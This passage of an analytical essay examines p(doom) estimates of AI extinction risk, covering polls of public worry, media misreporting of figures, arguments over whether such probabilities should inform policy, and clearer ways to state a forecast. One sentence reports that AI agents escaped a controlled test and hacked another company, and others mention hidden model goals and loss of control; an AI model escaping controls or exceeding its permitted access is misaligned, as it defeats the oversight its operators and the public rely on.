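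Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. That may be so, but a persuasive speaker can make an audience both more worried and more certain whether or not he is right. Soares was the speaker and co-wrote both the book and the paper, so he also had an interest in the result. The paper discloses most of these limitations.

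The event gives only rough evidence of how a p(doom) headline affects people, because the audience heard an hour of argument and the paper doesn't report whether Soares gave a probability. The survey form did contain percentage ranges, each with a description beside it. An attendee who agreed with an estimate of 12% would have had to tick the box for 5–20%, which was labelled "unlikely".

### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

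In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) report three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to see news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks but not less concerned about immediate harms, which already worried them considerably more. This is good evidence against the complaint, made by Albergotti and others after Hubinger's post, that talk of extinction makes the public forget about present problems. It doesn't settle whether such talk takes up legislators' or journalists' limited time.

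The experiments compared headlines on different subjects, not the same headline with and without a percentage. To measure the effect of Hubinger's number, researchers could show some people his full post and others the post without the sentence containing ">10%", then ask both groups how likely they think extinction is. They would need to ask again some weeks later, since people may forget a headline quickly.

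### YouGov's question since 2023

Pollsters began asking Americans about human extinction from AI before most Americans began hearing p(doom) figures on the news. In April 2023, YouGov asked people how worried they were, if at all, that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". It has since repeated the question in nearly the same words (YouGov, 2025; YouGov, 2026).

| When | People | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total |
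|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 19% | 27% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 18% | 28% | 46% |
| March 2025 | | | | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 16% | 27% | 43% |
| 31 March – 2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The total was therefore almost exactly the same after three years of warnings, podcasts and lists of p(doom) figures, though it dipped in between for no obvious reason. The rise from 37% to 43% in 2025 is only just larger than chance would easily explain, if the March sample was about the same size as the June one.

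The two polls of April 2023 also tested whether earlier questions had influenced the answers. In the larger poll, people had just read about an open letter that cited "profound risks to society and humanity", and some readers complained that this would frighten respondents. In the second poll, YouGov asked about the letter later, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people answer that AI couldn't possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The total was 46% in both polls.

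At 46%, AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race.

Naming a cause also seems to raise the figure. Earlier in the same poll, only 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Anyone worried that nuclear war will end the human race should be counted in that figure too, so it should have been at least as high as the 66% for nuclear war. Something similar may have happened in 2026. In February and March, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. A month later, 45% were concerned that AI would, though AI is only one technology. That gap is small enough to be chance.

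The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because it combines how likely people think something is with how bad it would be. Someone who puts extinction at 1% can truthfully say she is very concerned, since 1% is a lot when everyone would die. The answers therefore can't be turned into an average p(doom) for the public. A commenter under the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* thought the question's wording probably biased the results.

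Concern about extinction may have little effect on what people want from politicians. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction was likely and put AI in their top two. "Don't care" is a harsh description of the other 25%, since a voter can care about AI and still choose prices and health care. But either most of the 27% expect extinction in the distant future, or they don't mean much by "likely".

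YouGov's totals may hide a political split. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in the latest poll, reported in September 2026. Among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. If coverage caused the rise among liberals, it had no visible effect on conservatives, who could have seen much of the same news. Perhaps liberals also came to distrust AI companies for political reasons during those years. Overall concern had barely changed by April 2026, so much of the rise among liberals may have come in the next five months, unless concern had fallen in some other group by then.

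### Politico's 63%

The most widely repeated poll of September 2026 was one that the research firm Public First carried out for Politico. It questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September, less than a week after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) lists the three most worried answers, and the Russian site 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* ("Politico poll shows Americans' fears about artificial intelligence") gives the other two:

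| Will AI destroy humanity? | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% |
| Moderate risk | 26% |
| Very small risk | 15% |
| No risk | 7% |

Adding the first three rows gives 63%. The five rows add up to 85%, so about 15% apparently didn't give any of these answers.

An editor could instead draw the line after "significant" and report that 37% see a serious danger. Counting from the other end of the scale, the editor could report that 48% think the risk is moderate at most. Both figures are as accurate as 63%, and all three depend on what people mean by "moderate".

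Politico wrote that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The 63% covers answers from "certain" to "moderate" risk. Politico's wording is defensible but odd, because people who see a "very small risk" must also think that AI could destroy humanity, and including them would raise the figure to 78%. The Common Dreams headline changes "say" to "fear", though the article's first sentence gives the range of answers.

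Other outlets went further:

- Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, turned a judgement about risk into an emotion. Nobody had to be terrified to answer "moderate". "Now" also implies a change, which a single poll can't show.
- The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) has an accurate headline, but the line below it says that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk". Only 26% chose "moderate". The writer left out "at least", much as some reporters dropped "more than" from Hubinger's figure.
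- 72news.ru reported that 17% considered AI's destruction of humanity "almost certainly" possible. That is weaker than thinking it will almost certainly happen.

72news.ru also seems to have confused two questions. It gives 47.7% as the share of Americans who see such risks, alongside 50.8% in Britain and 45.1% in Germany. The American figure can't be right if 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk. It is close to the 48% of Americans in the poll who wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI, so the site probably reported support for a pause as fear of extinction.

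Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* gives a better one-sentence account than any of these, reporting that 63% think there is at least a "moderate risk". That account is two words longer than the Express Tribune's. The Talking Points Memo article also reported little difference between Republicans and Democrats, and The Blaze likewise stressed how closely the two sides agree. The same share of each side, 17%, expects near-certain doom, but the three answers together total 61% on the right and 72% on the left, mostly because more people on the left chose "significant".

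### Before and after 8 September

Three other large polls followed within two weeks. The table describes the question in each that comes closest to the danger Hubinger wrote about.

| Pollster | Dates in September 2026 | People | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 | 2,064 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
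| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | AI's current effect on society | 39% negative |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | Threat from future AI to human survival | 73% concerned |

The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% from April doesn't show that Hubinger and Coxon frightened more than a quarter of the country, because the two polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac's phrase, "a threat to human survival", is milder than YouGov's "the end of the human race on Earth", and a person can be concerned about a threat that she expects humanity to survive.

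The answer options probably mattered too. In YouGov's April poll, 18% said they weren't sure. In Quinnipiac's, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned and 25% not concerned, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*. That leaves about 2% without an opinion. Among YouGov respondents who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned, so the unsure answers could account for about nine points of the 28-point gap. The rest could come from the wording, how each pollster finds and interviews people, or a real change in opinion.

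A fair comparison needs the same pollster to ask the same question before and after 8 September, with the earlier poll ideally taken shortly before that date. No pollster is known to have done this with a question about extinction, but two repeated a more general question about AI.

Reuters/Ipsos had asked about AI's effect on society since March. The share of respondents who called it negative was 36% in August and 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September, the highest so far, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about four points could easily be chance. If the rise was real and came entirely from the 69% who had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, the share of that group who called AI's effect negative would have risen by a little over four points.

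Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In April 2025, 44% expected more harm. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that this had risen to 55% by mid-March 2026. In late September, after more than two weeks of headlines about extinction, it was 53%. The small fall is well within the margin of error, so we can conclude only that there was no large rise. The earlier 11-point increase came before the public had heard of Coxon.

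Neither question is about extinction. Someone could come to believe that AI will probably kill everyone in ten years and still expect it to be useful to her until then. The results are evidence against a general shift in opinion about AI in September, but fear of extinction could still have grown. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also quotes the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, who found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the same order of worries. Hubinger's post was about the threat from AI itself, which worried people less.

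Some pollsters describe a rapid change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll of 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". In Britain, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after what it called a series of warnings that week. Concern may well have risen quickly on the questions YouGov asked, but it is unclear how much of any rise was due to the warnings.

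The longest-running American poll series suggests that opinion can change sharply, though it did so long before September 2026. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% in the next three polls, through June 2026. In the first half of 2023, Hinton and Bengio began to speak out, AI leaders signed the statement on extinction, and millions of people first tried ChatGPT. Pew's figures can't show whether the warnings or ChatGPT made people more concerned, and the question covers only AI in daily life.

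Even a perfect pair of polls from 7 and 13 September would have the same difficulty, because so much else happened. On 12 September, the day before Public First began its interviews, Amodei called for slower development, and Altman and Musk supported him. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence that month, which Trump rejected. On 15 September Sanders and Steve Bannon were the main speakers at a forum in Washington on the dangers of AI. Earlier in the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Data centres, which many people dislike for their noise and effect on electricity bills, were also an issue in the campaigns for the November elections.

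Pollsters could separate some of these causes by asking people what they had heard. If only those who knew about Hubinger's figure had become more afraid of extinction, that would suggest the figure was the cause, though people who follow AI news differ from other people in many ways. Questioning the same people repeatedly would also help, because differences between samples couldn't then be mistaken for changes of mind. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put its main questions about AI to about 1,300 adults in February and March and to a similar number in June and July. If it repeats the questions, the summer results will be a much more recent baseline than YouGov's from April, but they will still predate both OpenAI's disclosure and Hubinger's post.

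## Whether researchers should give a number and journalists should print it

Polls can't yet show whether Hubinger's 10% changed public opinion. But legislators and officials hear such figures too, and they could restrict AI because of them before any poll shows a change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that governments shouldn't restrict AI on this basis. They reposted it in 2026, with "(still)" added before "too unreliable" in the title, because they thought p(doom) was influencing public debate and policy more than ever.

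### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Their reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify that probability to them.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability only with a reference class, a tested model, or proven skill at forecasting such questions.
3. AI extinction has no suitable reference class.
4. Nobody has a tested model of it.
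5. Nobody has proven skill at forecasting it.

If all five are true, governments shouldn't restrict AI on the strength of anyone's p(doom).

Narayanan and Kapoor want the people who receive AI risk forecasts to know that no validated method produced the numbers. This conclusion is narrower than the essay's title may suggest, since they don't object to such forecasts as an academic activity or as a guide to private decisions. In the 2026 repost they add that putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, that they aren't trying to stop safety advocates from using probabilities, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

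Liron Shapira disputes the need for a reference class or a model. In the show notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), he accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats probabilities as credences, so anyone can have a probability for anything. But they largely agree that people can put probabilities on unique events. They object only to a government limiting freedom because of a probability it can't explain. For example, if a government stops companies from releasing models that anyone can download, those companies can reasonably ask where the 10% came from.

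A reader, Aryeh Englander, made a better objection in the comments on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay. He accepted that the forecasts are unreliable, but didn't see how, given that uncertainty, Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They had also recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he thought the policies should also help if the risk is high.

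A footnote in the essay partly answers this by placing the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That principle only settles who must justify their position, so it can't show that the risk is low. It also assumes that only restrictions impose anything on people. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who is as sceptical of these forecasts as Narayanan and Kapoor, points out in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that those who bear most of the risk aren't those making the decisions. The people bearing the risk could also demand a justification. The first premise therefore supports asking both sides for arguments, but it is a poor reason to treat unrestricted development as the default.

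### Reference classes, models and track records

Tetlock has defended the use of reference classes for events that look unique. When people were forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015, no country had done so, but forecasters could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much further from any precedent, and that none of the suggested classes helps to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Their objection seems right if the goal is a percentage, but they acknowledge that precedents can still suggest what might go wrong.

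Their example of a tested model is asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. With both estimates, they can calculate the probability of such a catastrophe even though nobody has seen one.

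A forecaster can imitate this for AI by splitting the catastrophe into steps and estimating each one. Bates did so in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, combining uncertain estimates to arrive at about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. But the estimates are themselves judgements, and any errors in them carry over into the result. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a careful forecaster must allow for the chance that her model is wrong, and no model can calculate that chance. Splitting the problem up does let critics see which step they disagree with.

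Their argument about skill rests on a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. This habit changes only his forecasts for events less likely than 1%, and it worsens his score only slightly. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better under the logarithmic rule, a common scoring method. Under another method, the Brier score, it would take about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a forecaster who overestimates rare events.

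This goes too far, because the test is inefficient. If F and G forecast the same events, they share the same luck, and about 110,000 forecasts are enough under the logarithmic rule. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, somewhat more than a thousand are enough. The argument over AI is mostly between figures like 10% and 0.4%, not 1% and one in a million. Roughly a hundred questions about less likely events would be enough to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%.

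Someone who forecasts bankruptcies and earthquakes well may still forecast superintelligence badly. Even a forecaster's record on AI may not help readers choose between the existing estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, although the superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was an eighth of the AI experts'. The result supports the premise that nobody has proven skill at estimating that risk, and it undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that if anyone's figures deserve weight, the superforecasters' do.

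Premises 3 to 5 therefore hold up well. They justify the conclusion that no government should put a researcher's 10% into a cost–benefit calculation as if it were an accident rate. Doing so is tempting because even a 1% chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any policy. But the premises don't imply that a government should act as though the risk were zero.

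### The case for a number

Tetlock became interested in scoring forecasts because so many experts were vague. Harford gives the example of a warning that a country "may soon be facing a currency crisis", which sounds authoritative but has no deadline or definition of a crisis. Tetlock tied each forecast to something measurable, set a date and waited for the outcome.

Vague words also hide disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of people worried about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.12%. One of the 11 sceptics later wrote, in a comment that Astral Codex Ten published, that his group broadly agreed that even a 0.1% to 1% risk is "frighteningly high". Both groups could truthfully have told a journalist that the risk was frightening, without revealing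 that their estimates differed by a factor of more than 160.

Another argument for numbers is that people can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. As Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains, every decision involves an implicit forecast. Suppose a licensing rule would halve the risk from AI, and a legislator thinks it is worth passing only if it lowers the risk by at least one percentage point. She should vote for it if she puts the risk at 2% or more. If she votes against it, she is acting as though the risk were below 2%, even if she has never named a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this argument and still deny that she should adopt someone else's estimate of 10%.

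An alignment researcher who shrugs when an interviewer asks whether AI could kill everyone may also mislead viewers into thinking she isn't worried. But she can express worry without giving a percentage. Wolfe's September post gave no number, and it was clearly not reassuring.

Tetlock's remedy of scoring forecasts is hard to apply to extinction. Under the Brier score, a forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between her probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Hubinger's ten years pass safely, someone who said 10% gets a penalty of 0.01, someone who said 1% gets 0.0001, and someone who said 0% gets none. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to score the forecasts. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore say 0% whatever she believed, because 0% gets the best score whenever anyone survives to calculate it.

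Narayanan and Kapoor worry about the opposite incentive. The logarithmic rule infinitely penalises a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to report the higher end of her range. This incentive exists for forecasts of bankruptcy but not of extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecast. The organisers of the 2022 tournament tried to avoid the problem by rewarding people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that this encourages groupthink, particularly now that everyone can look up the earlier medians.

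Tetlock's argument that numbers make forecasters accountable therefore fails for extinction, but the other benefits he claims don't depend on the outcome. Writing down the 20% and the 0.12% immediately exposed a real disagreement. Even Narayanan and Kapoor use numbers this way. They remark that Lina Khan's 15% was about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which shows readers how far the two are from her view more clearly than an adjective would.

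### What a number implies

Jake Gold objects to Hubinger's post, arguing that a percentage implies expertise and data that nobody has. He grants that probabilities can help technical people compare and revise their beliefs. But he notes that Hubinger finished university in 2019 and Coxon had spent three years in AI labs, and says neither has broad experience of biology, infrastructure, government or how complex systems fail.

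More experience wouldn't solve this. Scribner reports that Hinton, who has worked on neural networks for decades, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Gold's point would therefore hold even if Hubinger were much older. Hubinger is an expert on whether current alignment methods work, but nobody is an expert on how often AI causes extinction. A researcher can reduce the confusion by saying which of her claims come from her work and which are guesses, but some will remain because her job is usually why she was asked.

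Harford, by contrast, worries that people swap p(doom) figures instead of discussing what to do. He compares many predictions to small talk and to a snack that is addictive but hardly nutritious. He also retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a big mainframe maker who forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because they hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

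The story applies well to AI. A government could learn that the risk is exactly 10% and still not know whether to license data centres, pay for alignment research or guard against engineered viruses. It is less clear whether the figures displace discussion of what to do. In September 2026 the debate moved within days from Hubinger's percentage to the pace of AI development, though it might have turned to that subject without him.

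### Ranges and conditions

A researcher can be more informative by giving a range and her reasons instead of a single number like "10%". Scott Alexander does this in *My AI Opinions* for the arrival of advanced AI, which he defines as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then gives reasons it could come sooner (AI could speed up AI research), later (computing power could run short) or much later (he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything").

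A range for a single event is harder to interpret than a range of dates. "1% to 51%" could mean that the researcher changes her mind from day to day, or that she thinks reasonable people could hold any view in between. It could also mean that she is 90% sure of an argument that puts the risk at 1%, and gives the remaining 10% to one that puts it at 51%. In that case her overall probability is 6%, but a reader who takes the middle of the range will think it is 26%. Bates warns that an average can also mislead when estimates differ by several orders of magnitude.

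She can also give conditional forecasts. For Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. They did so once assuming that AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and once assuming that by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
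|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These medians show that the typical expert's answer depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* used a more specific condition. If AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a test of virology troubleshooting, the median expert thought the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%. This condition is more useful than "if things go badly" because anyone can check whether AI has met a benchmark.

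However, the condition in a forecast doesn't necessarily cause the outcome, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls a known flaw in conditional forecasting. Rapid progress might be more likely in a world where companies neglect safety. Then some of the gap between the two rows would be due to the neglect, and slowing progress would achieve less than the table suggests. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI has no sensible "no safety effort" baseline, since companies already work on making AI controllable in order to sell it. A partial solution is to describe what people are already doing and use that as the baseline, as in the survey of 272 experts that NDTV shortened to "a 10 per cent chance". MIT FutureTech defined "business as usual" for them as a world where organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI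 risks.

### Actions and reasons

Researchers can also leave out the percentage and say that the risk is high enough to justify a particular action. The 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority came close to this, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with it, praise it for being blunt. A risk researcher who commented on Gary Marcus's newsletter argued that people care about p(doom) only as it relates to specific decisions, so an analyst should begin by working out what level of risk would change each one. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks already call a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years "intolerable", which would normally make mitigation mandatory. A researcher who believes that the risk from AI has reached this level can say so without specifying whether her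 own estimate is 12% or 40%.

But whether a risk is "high enough" to justify an action also depends on what the action costs. A researcher who wants licensing might put the risk at 20%, or she might put it at 0.5% and assume that licensing is cheap. An economist who knows that licensing is expensive should ignore her advice in the second case but perhaps not in the first, and he can't tell from "high enough" which case it is.

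Journalists could report the reasoning behind researchers' estimates. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from Lex Fridman's podcast. It found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree on a good deal, including what AI can do now and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AIs the way a spam filter blocks junk mail, and thinks that countermeasures follow every breakthrough. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Readers learn far more from these arguments than from the two men's estimates of "less than 0.01%" and "more than 99.9%".

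Reasoning takes up space, though. Koçak and colleagues found that a typical conclusion rested on about five premises, and that in 76% of cases the speaker had left at least one unstated. A reporter has to guess the missing premise or call the speaker to ask. Readers also can't tell from the reasons alone how much weight a speaker gives them. Someone could accept everything LeCun says about countermeasures and still think they have a 5% chance of failing.

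Researchers can explain a risk without giving a probability by doing a pre-mortem, in which they imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out how. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes one about an AI-enabled terrorist attack that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. He and his co-authors concluded that the attackers would most likely use either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Unlike a percentage, this conclusion directs attention to particular safeguards. But a detailed story can make an unlikely disaster seem likely.

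### The Automatic AI Risks Outlook

Amanda Shendruk, who calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", would rather readers looked at harm that has already occurred, and recommends the AI Incident Database. It has collected more than 1,600 alleged harms and near misses, from a self-driving car that hit a child to a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly a million dollars. People submit the incidents by hand, so the monthly totals depend on how much people notice and report as well as on how much harm AI does. A count of past incidents is also of very little help in estimating the risk of extinction.

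The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), which Tetlock is helping to run, is meant to connect small harms with large ones. Its AI forecasters cover disasters up to the death of 10% of the world's population, and Harford thinks the results for smaller losses may be informative about larger ones. For 2050, the forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids, at 8.5%, and the chance of one caused by AI at under 5%. The AI figure is similar to those of the human experts in the table above, who gave 1% or 5% by 2050 depending on the speed of progress.

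AI forecasters are a reasonable choice for this job, since they can answer hundreds of questions and update the answers daily. Telling the Future reports that by July 2026 the best were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on one benchmark. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that two of them took the top places in a mixed competition in September. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests on the forecasting site Metaculus up to May, found that professional human forecasters still beat individual bots. All of these tests used ordinary questions that would be settled within a few months.

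Small disasters may also have different causes from large ones. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage to come most often from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A forecaster who correctly predicts that faulty software will black out a city has shown that she understands power grids, but not necessarily that she can judge the risk of a larger disaster. People on both sides seem to agree that near-term events will settle little. Participants in the adversarial collaboration looked for the questions with answers by 2030 that would most change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-point gap between the two groups by about one percentage point.

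Even forecasts of smaller disasters depend on who answers. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a question on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, about an AI disaster with at least a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. Users put it at 32%. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey put their 50-death version at 62% by 2050, with a one-in-four chance that, if it happened, it would happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. The experts' event is easier to meet and has a later deadline, so its probability should be higher than Manifold's, but it is about half as high. The two groups answered at different times, and medians don't multiply exactly, but the mismatch is large. Unlike forecasts of human extinction, these can be checked after their deadlines pass.

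### From "15%" to an answer

None of these alternatives replaces a number for every purpose, but a researcher can combine several in one answer. For example, the invented researcher thinks there is a 60% chance of superhuman AI by 2045 and a 25% chance that humans would then lose control of it. When an interviewer asks for her p(doom), she says "15%".

She should give the event and date first. For the condition, she can use the two figures behind her 25%, which were 40% without new safeguards and 10% with them. Multiplying each by the 60% gives 24% and 6%. She has to say that her range describes how unsure she is of the overall figure, or people will confuse it with the gap between 24% and 6%. For the reason and for what would change her mind, she should choose something that others could check. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) produced 75 questions of this kind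 from interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, so finding something checkable is possible, though it takes preparation.

Her full answer might be:

> "I think there's about a 15% chance that humans lose control of AI by 2045, though I'd expect humanity to survive in most of those cases. The chance is 24% if nobody develops better safeguards and 6% if somebody does, and I think those two outcomes are equally likely. This is a judgement, and I could defend an overall figure anywhere between 10% and 20%. My main reason is that we can't reliably tell what goals an AI has learned. If auditors could consistently find goals that someone had hidden in a model as a test, I'd go down to about 6%. If a company built superhuman AI before auditors could do that, I'd go up to 40%."

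The answer takes less than a minute to say. The 40% at the end is higher than the 24% because it assumes somebody has already built superhuman AI, so she no longer multiplies by 60%. The answer meets Yudkowsky's objection to single figures, since it shows that she thinks the danger depends on what people do. It also includes the explanation Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters for, though not a reference class, a tested model or a track record. They would still tell a legislator not to rely on the 15%, but the legislator could take the audit test seriously without accepting any of the percentages.

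A journalist who has only the "15%" should ask the researcher what it refers to. If she can't be reached, it is best to report what she said about the danger and omit the figure, or to print it with a note that she didn't define it. Omitting it loses little, because readers can't interpret an undefined 15%.

### The headline

An editor has room for about 15 words. This one uses 16:

**Researcher's estimate: 24% risk of losing control of AI by 2045, or 6% with new safeguards**

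This wording includes the event, the date and the condition, and it makes clear that the figure is one person's estimate. It is much better than "AI expert sees 15% chance of doom" or the Irish Times headline, which combined Hubinger's 10% estimate with Coxon's 2030 date.

The headline leaves out her overall 15%, her range, her reason and the audit result that would change her mind. It also omits that she expects humanity to survive in most of the cases that worry her, so some readers will take "losing control" to mean extinction. Readers also can't tell that both figures account for a 40% chance that nobody builds superhuman AI by 2045.

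The contrast between 24% and 6% also reads like a promise that new safeguards would cut the risk by three-quarters. She might believe that, or she might think that safeguards are most likely to appear when companies are already being careful, in which case forcing them on a careless company would help less. The interviewer would have to ask her which she meant, and the headline would have no room for the answer. Anyone who reposts the headline can also cut it off at the comma, and the 24% will then circulate without the 6%.
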